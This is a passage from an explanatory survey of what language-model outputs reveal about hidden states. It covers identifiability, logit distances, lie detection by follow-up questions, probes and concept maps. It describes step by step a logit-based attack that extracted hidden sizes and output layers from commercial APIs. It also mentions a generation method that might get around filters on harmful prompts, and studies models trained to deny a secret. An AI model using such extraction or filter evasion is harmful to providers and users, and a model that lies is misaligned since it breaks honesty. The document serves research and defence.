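L is invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ is the same for every text. A must be invertible, because otherwise the hidden states f(x) could not span all d dimensions. The unembedding differences are multiplied by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, so the two changes cancel in the dot product.

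The theorem implies that linear probes can extract the same information from both models' last hidden states. For example, if w · f(x) + b distinguishes English texts from French ones in the first model, then (Aᵀw) · f′(x) + b gives exactly the same values in the second. Distances and angles between hidden states may differ, however, since A can stretch the space.

The theorem doesn't supply human-readable concepts. One model might store (2, 1, 0) where another stores (3, 1, 2), and the outputs give no reason to prefer either set of coordinates. A researcher still needs a probe and labelled texts to find out whether some direction tracks latitude.

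The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. It treats f as any function from texts to vectors, so a deep network and a lookup table like Block's could implement the same f. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### When the outputs miss part of the hidden state

Suppose that in the three-number example, every token's unembedding had the same third number. The differences between unembeddings would then all have a zero in third place, so the third number of the hidden state would not affect any probability. Two models could give identical outputs even if one stored the language of the text there and the other stored noise.

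*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows what the outputs still determine when diversity fails in this way. It projects the hidden states and unembeddings onto the parts that contribute to the dot product. If two models have the same output distribution, an invertible linear map connects these parts of the two models, even if their hidden states differ in size. The number of dimensions in the contributing part, which the paper calls the effective complexity, is also the same in both. Outside that part, the hidden states can differ in any way, including non-linearly.

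Some geometry inside a model is therefore visible in its probabilities. Researchers have often found that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that these two differences are parallel, within the part that contributes, exactly when some fixed number β satisfies

log [p(easy|s) / p(easiest|s)] = β · log [p(lucky|s) / p(luckiest|s)]

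for every text s. If β is 1, a change of text that makes "easiest" ten times as likely relative to "easy" does the same for "luckiest" relative to "lucky". An observer with enough log-probabilities could look for this pattern without seeing a hidden state, although no finite set of texts would prove that it always holds. The same equation could also hold for four meaningless strings, so people still have to judge whether a pattern corresponds to a concept such as the superlative.

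They apply similar reasoning to yes-or-no questions. For example, a text s might be followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the hidden state after the question that determines the odds of "yes" against "no" may be a linear function of f(s), the hidden state before the question, plus a constant. A linear probe on f(s) could then predict those odds before the question is added. If this relation involves only the parts of the hidden states that contribute to the outputs, either all models with the same output distribution have it or none do.

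Even so, this would not prove that the model uses f(s) to answer. A standard transformer uses the last hidden state at each position only to predict the next token. Later positions draw on earlier layers instead, so the model would have to answer the question from those layers, without using the information the probe found in f(s).

### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained models practically never have exactly the same output distribution, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent hidden states. The answer depends on how we measure "nearly". A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

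KL = Σ p(y|x) · log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

summed over the tokens y and averaged over inputs x. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their hidden states.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with an image classifier instead of a language model. Each label's unembedding is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the hidden states for pictures with that label cluster around the arrow. A second model has the same arrows but assigns the labels to them in a different order. Each cluster moves with its label, so every picture is as close to its own arrow as before, but "cat" may now sit between "ship" and "truck" instead of between "dog" and "deer". A linear map can stretch, rotate or flip the plane, but it can't change which clusters are neighbours.

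As all the arrows get longer and the hidden states stay fixed, both models become nearly certain of the same label for every picture, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the models' hidden states never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of hidden states and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

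The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each label by its probability. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, one model gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, while the other does the reverse. This adds only 0.000007 to the divergence. But the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" differ by 6.9 between the models, and log-odds determine the geometry.

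As a result, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still organise their hidden states differently. Something like this happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states was only 0.55.

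This example illustrates the mechanism better than the theorem. The two networks performed equally well but did not give similar probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them. The researchers had also restricted the hidden states to two dimensions, where ten clusters have little room and each can have only two neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar representations. For each label, they scale the log-probabilities by how much the label's log-odds vary across inputs, subtract one model's values from the other's, and take the standard deviation of the differences. They do the same across labels for a set of inputs, and the largest of these standard deviations normally determines the distance. If the distance is at most ε and the hidden states have M dimensions, a measure of the representations' dissimilarity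 that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε.

The guarantee is weak for large models because it only rules anything out when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0001 for 4,096. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply, at a distance of about 1.55.

Larger networks may avoid the problem on their own. In another experiment, researchers trained networks to label points on a plane by their direction from the centre. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks had more similar hidden states, and their output distributions were closer under the new distance. All the networks were tiny, with two-dimensional hidden states, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

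Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler distance with a similar guarantee. They shift each model's logits to average zero for every input, then take the root mean square of the distance between the two models' logit vectors. If this logit distance is small enough, the models' hidden states must be close to a linear transformation of each other, and a linear probe can approximately read a concept from one model if it can read that concept from the other.

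They also show how little a small KL divergence guarantees. If every token has a probability of at least τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 53 million. A divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared logit distance of 53,000.

The choice between the two measures had a large effect when student networks learned to copy a teacher network. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird, along with an attribute of each picture such as the colour of the crest. Some students learned to match the teacher's class probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, and others by minimising one of two versions of the logit distance.

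| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained on logit distance | 0.92 | 0.75 and 0.72 |

The first student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but a linear probe could read the attribute only slightly more often than chance (0.03). Comparing the two networks' top answers would not have revealed this. The evidence comes from image models, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models for future work. They also note that other researchers have found linearly similar hidden states in models trained in the usual way, so something about training may lead to similar solutions even though the KL divergence doesn't guarantee them.

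These results make unlikely tokens important to anyone studying a language model through an interface. Two models can match on every token an observer is likely to sample, and on most of the probability in a top-20 list, while the logits that would reveal their different geometry belong to lower-ranked tokens.

### Measuring the hidden state by stacking logits

An observer who can see the logits for many prompts can work out how many numbers the hidden state contains. In the three-number example, every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same three vectors, with the hidden state's numbers as the weights. A table with one row of logits per prompt therefore has at most three linearly independent rows, however many prompts it covers. The number of independent rows is the table's rank. For a real model, the rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches the size of the hidden state.

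Rounding errors make the later rows look slightly independent. The observer therefore computes the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For five of them, the estimate differed from the true size by at most one.

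The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has 768 numbers. The method found 757 dimensions, and further analysis showed that the model effectively used only that many. The diversity condition does seem to fail for this model, at least to within rounding error.

The same calculation recovers the output layer, the matrix W that contains all the unembeddings, but only multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. Carlini and colleagues prove that W cannot be recovered exactly from the logits. As in the identifiability theorem, the outputs determine the unembeddings only up to a change of coordinates.

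Commercial interfaces didn't return full logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface showed the top five log-probabilities and let users add a chosen amount to any token's logit. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five with the token that was originally most likely. They then took the difference between each boosted token's log-probability and that of the originally most likely token, and subtracted the boost to get the true difference in logits. They could cover the whole vocabulary by repeating this with other tokens.

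The researchers tried this method, with OpenAI's permission, on five models available in January 2024. For one or two dollars each, they found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. Recovering the whole output layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish those sizes. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct.

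OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past the last layer, because the earlier layers are non-linear. They also showed that a provider could make the method overestimate the model's hidden dimension by adding random numbers to the hidden state, and used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

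Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent attack that needs less access in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They assume that the interface returns only the log-probability of each sampled token and that users can't change the logits. To fill in a table, they need to sample the same tokens after many different prompts. They therefore use strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which make the model spread its probability over many tokens. They sample up to a million times per prompt and keep the tokens that appear after every prompt.

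The estimates of hidden size for 32 open models were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10%. The attack typically needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. In this form, it can't be used on interfaces that return no log-probabilities, such as Claude's.

### From the next token to whole continuations

The rank of an ordinary table of logits is limited by the size of the hidden state, because each logit is a dot product with that state. No such limit is built in if the table also covers the model's predictions after possible continuations of the text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies tables of this second kind. Each row represents a history, which is the text so far, and each column represents a possible future text f and a token z. The entry is the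 logit of z after the history followed by f, so a row records how the model would respond to many continuations of the same history.

Golowich and colleagues built tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values decreased roughly as a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α). Their squares have a finite sum only if α exceeds 1/2. In that case, a table of some fixed rank can approximate the full table to a given relative accuracy, however many histories and futures the full table contains. If α is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows with the table. They measured an α of about 0.536 for the open model OLMo-7b and 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before any training.

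The exponent, 0.536, is only slightly above 1/2, so the relative error of the best rank-r approximation falls only as r^(−0.036). Halving that error would take more than 200 million times the rank. The researchers also measured error by KL divergence, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens. By that measure, the approximation improved steadily between ranks 5 and 500, at a similar rate for tables of different sizes. Saying that these models' predictions compress well is more accurate than saying that they have a small, definite number of dimensions.

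Histories with similar rows usually had similar meanings. The linear relationships between rows were similar across models, and they largely persisted when the researchers shuffled the tokens in the futures into nonsense. This suggests that the relationships reflect something about the histories and don't depend entirely on which futures are used.

The researchers used these relationships to continue a text without showing it to the model during generation. They first expressed the row for the target text as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. To generate each token, they gave the model each of the other histories followed by the tokens generated so far, summed the resulting logits using the same weights, applied the softmax and sampled. They generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 targets.

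The method worked even when the other histories were shuffled nonsense. Its probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context, and the continuations usually contained clear traces of the target. But finding the weights required querying the model on the target itself. Golowich and colleagues expect that another model could supply the weights, which might let someone get around a filter on harmful prompts, but they haven't tested this.

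If the rank were exactly d for all histories and futures, d numbers would be enough to summarise any history. Golowich and colleagues prove that a simple model could then reproduce the language model's outputs exactly. The simple model keeps a state of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and applies a softmax to a linear function of the state. This result covers only the outputs, and the original model could still compute them quite differently.

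An observer could also learn the simple model efficiently by requesting logits for chosen texts. The number of queries grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. Random samples of text would not be enough, because even rank-2 models can produce patterns that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the guarantee to models whose rank is only approximately low. They used a simplified version of their algorithm to learn a rank-4,000 imitation of a small story-writing model, and the imitation produced readable but clumsy sentences. The guarantee requires the approximation error to fall as a high inverse power of the rank, but in their measurements on an OLMo model with about a billion parameters,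 the error fell only as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error would take about a thousand times the rank.

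## Reading hidden information from short answers

A one-word answer reveals very little about the hidden state behind it. An observer can learn more by looking at the scores of words the model didn't choose, or by asking more questions. Both give the observer more numbers to interpret, usually by training a probe, or decoder, on labelled cases.

### Properties nobody asked about

*What do your logits know?* tests the first approach on vision-language models, which take an image together with text. Researchers at Apple showed three of these models pictures, asked whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was in the image, and told the models to reply in one word. They then trained linear probes to recover facts they hadn't asked about, such as whether the sphere was metal or rubber.

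Their main test used 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects each. Every object was a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. All questions about one picture went into the same part of the data, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a picture from its training.

Some probes used hidden states, and others used only logits for the first word of the answer. The researchers chose the logits of the tokens that reached the highest scores anywhere in the training data. The top two were "Yes" and "No". The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The first three columns show balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged across categories. The last column shows the average error, in objects, of the probe's estimate of how many other objects were in the scene.

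| What the probe saw | Colour | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Top two logits | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Two logits per layer of the model | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen logits per layer | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fifteen per layer, but only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
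| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" give only one log-odds value, and so only one dimension of the hidden state, which explains why the probe learned almost nothing from them. The models have between 33 and 41 layers, so taking two logits per layer gives roughly 70 token logits. These were enough to predict the object's colour as well as the hidden states did. The other two models showed the same pattern. LLaVA-7B scored 0.79 on colour from two logits per layer and 0.81 from hidden states, and Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.75 and 0.78.

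The colour scores somewhat overstate how much the probes recovered from the picture, because many of the questions named the colour. After a question about a yellow sphere, a probe could get the colour right by detecting the word "yellow", without any information from the picture. The researchers therefore scored the properties mentioned in the question separately from the rest. The probes did better on the mentioned properties, but they also predicted the others better than chance, even from only the 10 to 13 logits for variants of "yes" and "no", such as "NO".

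Less information about the rest of the scene reached the logits. Probes that predicted which colours, shapes, materials and sizes occurred among the other objects had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.64 with two logits per layer, and 0.65 to 0.87 with hidden states. Another experiment used ordinary photographs. The model was asked about an object, and the probe predicted whether there was a person in the picture. The probe's score was 0.50 with the top two logits, 0.73 with two per layer, 0.92 with thirteen per layer and 0.94 with the hidden states.

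Someone using a commercial interface would see at most about 20 logits. To imitate this, the researchers replaced all the others with the lowest visible one. The best score for colour then fell to 0.48, and the score for the presence of a person to 0.58. Both were well below the scores with full logits but above chance. In a test on two properties, probes beat chance after training on about 100 queries and improved little after about 5,000.

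Changing one word in a text also affects a model's next-token probabilities later on. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Later in the text, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions shrank towards zero, but the stored probabilities still differed in many of their digits, mostly for unlikely tokens. Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts from such probabilities, which shows that they carry usable information about earlier text.

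Any information a probe can read from the logits must also have been in the last hidden state, so an observer can establish from outputs alone that the information was present. Establishing whether the model used it is harder. The colour barely affected the odds of "Yes" against "No", but this does not show that the model ignored colour when it answered. A model that found the sphere by its colour would say "Yes" to a blue sphere and a red one alike, so an observer could not infer the colour from the odds even though the model had relied on it.

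### Catching lies with unrelated questions

An observer who sees only "yes" or "no" can still build a long list of numbers by asking many questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this method to detect lies. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. For example, GPT-3.5 normally answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it might say London when told to lie.

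After each answer, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. They reset the conversation after every question, so the replies couldn't influence each other. Of these questions, 24 concerned lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), 10 were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 had no clear answer, including one in an invented language. The replies form a vector z with 48 entries, and a logistic regression turns it into a probability:

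P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A question gets a positive weight if "yes" is a more common answer to it after a lie than after an honest answer, if the other answers are the same. The training and test data came from 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers by GPT-3.5. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

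The average AUC was above 0.99 on topics absent from training. The same detector, without retraining, scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, and 0.88 and 0.80 on the smaller models Alpaca and Vicuna. It scored 0.76 in role-plays where lying helped the model reach a goal, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed. It failed on one of five fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B (0.46), and when the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user (0.42).

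The detector usually improved when it received the log-odds of "yes" against "no" instead of the replies. The largest gain came when models lied about only one topic and the detector used only the questions without clear answers, where AUC rose from 0.55 with replies to 0.99 with log-odds. The lie had shifted the probabilities while changing few of the replies.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also investigated what the detector was responding to. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It gave false alarms when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when the model had since been told to be truthful. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still rated the model as honest. The detector therefore seems to respond to whether the model is currently disposed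 to lie, much more than to whether its last statement was false. Someone who saw only the detector's AUC could easily have thought it detected false statements.

### Representations built from follow-up answers

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, extended the method to other properties, mainly whether a model's answer is correct. If x is the original question, a the model's answer and qⱼ a follow-up question, the j-th entry of their vector is

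zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one. They used about 50 follow-ups. Some asked about the answer ("Are you able to explain your answer?"), but GPT-4 had written 40 of them, and many of these had no obvious bearing on it ("Can you create images?"). The vector also included the model's confidence before and after answering and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option. A linear classifier then learned to predict from the vector whether the answer was right.

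The researchers compared this with classifiers that used the model's hidden state at the last token, all its logits, or only its probability of answering "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?" The table shows the AUCs for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Task | Follow-up vector | Hidden state | Full logits | One confidence question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
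| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense choices (WinoGrande) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Detecting hate speech (DHate) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The follow-up vector clearly outperformed the other methods on open questions but did clearly worse on hate speech. On WinoGrande, every method did little better than chance. The follow-up vector also did worse on OpenAI's models. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, its AUC was 0.68, slightly below those of two methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree.

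A list of about 50 probabilities can outperform a hidden state with thousands of numbers, partly because the comparison used a single hidden state, while each follow-up question made the model process its answer again. Another reason is that a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, which for this model contained at most 1,000 questions per task. A later experiment supports the second explanation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replaced the log-odds in a lie detector with hidden states from the same follow-up questions, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

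Without access to probabilities, an observer can ask each follow-up k times and use the share of "yes" replies. Sam and colleagues show that with n labelled cases, the error in the classifier's weights then shrinks in proportion to

1/√n + √n/k

so k has to grow faster than the square root of n. In a test with GPT-3.5, estimating the probabilities by sampling lowered the AUC by less than 0.02.

As a control, the researchers replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about rain pattering on a window. The questions generally worked better, but the model's responses to the unrelated sentences also helped predict whether its answer was right. A model's reply to "Are you sure?" may therefore help predict whether its answer is right without being a report of how sure it is. Sam and colleagues say they treat the probabilities as abstract inputs to a classifier and do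 not claim that these inputs explain the model's behaviour.

The vectors also reflect properties that we wouldn't call the model's concepts. A classifier could distinguish two copies of the same Llama model, one storing its numbers with 16 bits and the other with 32, with an AUC of at least 0.97. It learned the pattern of small rounding differences across all the probabilities, so its success doesn't show that the model represents its own numerical precision.

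### What the decoder has learned

A decoder trained to separate labeled cases can use any difference between them. In another experiment, Sam and colleagues gave GPT models system prompts (hidden instructions from a developer) that told them either to be helpful or to answer incorrectly. A classifier distinguished the two with an accuracy of 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini. But these instructions are part of the model's input, and Morris and colleagues had shown that input text leaves traces in the probabilities. The classifier could therefore have detected the wording of the instructions without detecting anything like an intention to mislead.

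The original conversation is still in the prompt when the model reads each follow-up question, so the model can work out the relevant information afresh. A decoder may therefore predict errors from follow-up answers even if the model had no sign of them when it first answered.

Predicting whether a model's answer is correct may not require self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict both their own and each other's mistakes. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did. A decoder could do well by recognising hard questions, which both models tend to get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore proposes comparing probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, using only questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the probes on the model's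 own hidden states still predict its correctness better, those states contain information beyond the question's difficulty.

Transfer to new cases rules out some of these alternatives. A detector that relied on the wording of an instruction to lie should fail on models that lie without one, but the 2023 detector worked on most of the fine-tuned models. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier on SQuAD and got an AUC of 0.90 on Natural Questions. A classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, where the confidence question alone scored 0.78, so the extra questions added almost nothing. A classifier trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.78 for the confidence question.

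Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the unrelated-questions method on newer models and different kinds of lies. They trained a separate detector for each model, so the detectors didn't need to transfer between models. The detectors worked fairly well when prompts told models to lie about trivia. The researchers then trained models to have a secret, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. One of these models used feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. On these trained models, the detectors' median AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and their balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing.

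Training wasn't the main reason for this failure, at least for the gender secret. When the researchers gave an ordinary model the same secret through a prompt, the detector's balanced accuracy was still only 0.51. The detector had learned from false answers to science questions, and what it learned didn't extend to denying knowledge about a user. This suggests that it had found signs of some kinds of lying rather than a general concept of lying. A probe that used hidden states also fell to near chance on the trained models (0.52), so the problem isn't limited to methods that use outputs.

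The labels can be wrong. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It would give the same answer if it had changed its belief or learned a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of the secret in the model's written reasoning and in new tasks such as the French translation. They accept that this is a form of lie detection and that it favours lies that can be detected in some way.

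A correctly labelled decoder that transfers well still doesn't show whether the model uses the information the decoder reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B after instructing it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features. They ranked these features first by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

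When the researchers removed features that ranked high on both lists, 13% to 27% of the model's answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. So the model used some of the information in the probe's output, but much of that information made little difference to the answer.

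A model can use information that a probe can barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network's state that represented the objects, but swapping in values from another image didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, especially if the decoder sees only a few output probabilities.

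## Building concept maps from many small judgements

A decoder needs labelled cases, such as lies and honest answers, so the observer must decide in advance what to look for. Another method, which psychologists use to study human concepts, is to ask people for many small comparisons between objects, then look for an arrangement of the objects that would explain the answers. In this map, similar objects lie close together. Researchers now do the same with language models. A choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits of information, but thousands of choices about overlapping sets of objects together constrain the map.

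### From odd ones out to positions

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the two that are most similar, leaving the third as the odd one out (*VICE*, 2022). The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. For example, people may pair tomato and milk when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks (*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, 2019).

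To build a map from these choices, researchers give each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them negative, and treat the dot product of two lists as the similarity of the two objects. The probability that someone pairs i with j and leaves out k is then a softmax over the three possible pairs:

p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

The numbers start out random. Gradient descent then adjusts them to reduce the loss

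L = −Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σ x

The first sum covers all recorded choices. The second adds up every number in the map, so the fit keeps a number above zero only if it helps explain the choices. The constant λ sets how strong this penalty is. Other methods use distances between points instead of dot products.

In a small invented example, a cobra, a gecko, a hammer and a saw form four triplets. When shown both reptiles and one tool, a model picks the tool as the odd one out, whether it is the hammer or the saw. When shown the cobra and both tools, it picks the cobra. The researcher keeps the fourth triplet (gecko, hammer, saw) for testing. If all the map's numbers were zero, every pair would have a probability of one third, and the loss on the three choices would be 3 × log 3, or 3.30, which is much higher than the loss for two other possible maps.

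| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Cobra | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gecko | (1.5, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Hammer | (0, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Saw | (0.5, 2) | (0, 1.5) |
| Loss on the three choices, without the penalty | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Predicted probability that the gecko is the odd one out in the fourth triplet | 0.87 | 0.21 |

Map B fits the recorded choices better, but it places the gecko so close to the hammer that it predicts the saw will be the odd one out in the fourth triplet. If the model picks the gecko, the researcher should prefer map A. Researchers therefore test a map on choices they left out of the fit.

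Researchers don't need to collect every triplet. A widely used set of 1,854 everyday objects forms about 1.06 billion triplets, and the 2019 paper's map of human concepts used 0.13% of them.

### One model, three tasks

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, tests whether different tasks lead to the same map. The researchers used 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and built a three-dimensional map from each of three tasks. In the first, some people listed features such as "has claws", and others judged which items had each feature. In the second, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the third, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

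In the second task, 18 people made 3,600 choices. A map fitted to 90% of these choices predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People also agreed with each other 75% of the time. The three human maps were similar, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from people in the United States. Distances in the feature map accounted for 96% of the variation in the triplet map and 84% in the ratings map. The figure was 72% between the triplet and ratings maps.

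GPT-3's triplet map predicted 78% of GPT-3's held-out choices, slightly better than the human map predicted people's choices. But the map from GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of GPT-3's other two maps, and for only 14% of the variation in the human triplet map. Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack the stable core of concepts that seems to guide people across tasks.

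Most of this inconsistency came from the ratings. GPT-3's feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, as much as the two least similar human maps. A model that had stable concepts but used the seven-point scale poorly could produce the same pattern. Agreement is also easier with these items than with a more varied set, because any map that separates tools from reptiles gets many distances roughly right.

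The study shows that held-out prediction isn't enough, because a map can predict new answers to one kind of question very well without describing how the model answers another.

### Millions of choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used a much larger dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the 1,854 objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers prompted both models for an answer followed by an explanation, but used only the answer. They fitted maps with the loss above and kept 66 dimensions to match an existing map of human choices. Adding more dimensions barely improved the predictions.

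| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the map predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated upper limit | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely matched a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Guessing would give 33.3%. The upper limit is below 100% because the same triplet doesn't always get the same answer. To estimate this limit for the models, the researchers asked each model about each of 1,000 triplets at least 14 times.

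Most dimensions had an obvious theme, such as animals, food or vehicles. GPT-3.5 had more specific categories than people, such as separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, but it had no dimensions for colours such as red. The researchers chose the labels themselves by looking at the objects with the highest values on each dimension.

Some of this order could come from the fitting method, which requires non-negative numbers and penalises large totals, and so favours dimensions that apply to a few similar objects. As a check, Du and colleagues repeated the fit from 20 random starting points, and 37 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions reappeared with an average correlation above 0.90. They also applied the method to random representations, and the resulting dimensions had no recognisable themes.

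Du and colleagues also tested the method on choices computed from the internal features of open models. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses a similar procedure, which treats the two objects in each triplet whose activations have the largest dot product as the chosen pair. In Du and colleagues' test, the fitted maps were about 90% as accurate as the original features on held-out triplets. The method can therefore recover most of a known structure. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 stores 66 numbers for each object, because the researchers chose that number.

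For two open models, Du and colleagues compared similarities inferred from each model's choices with similarities computed from its internal features. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2-VL features came from the part of the network that processes images, before the language layers that produce the answer, so some of the mismatch may be due to using features from that part.

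### Why the conclusions differ

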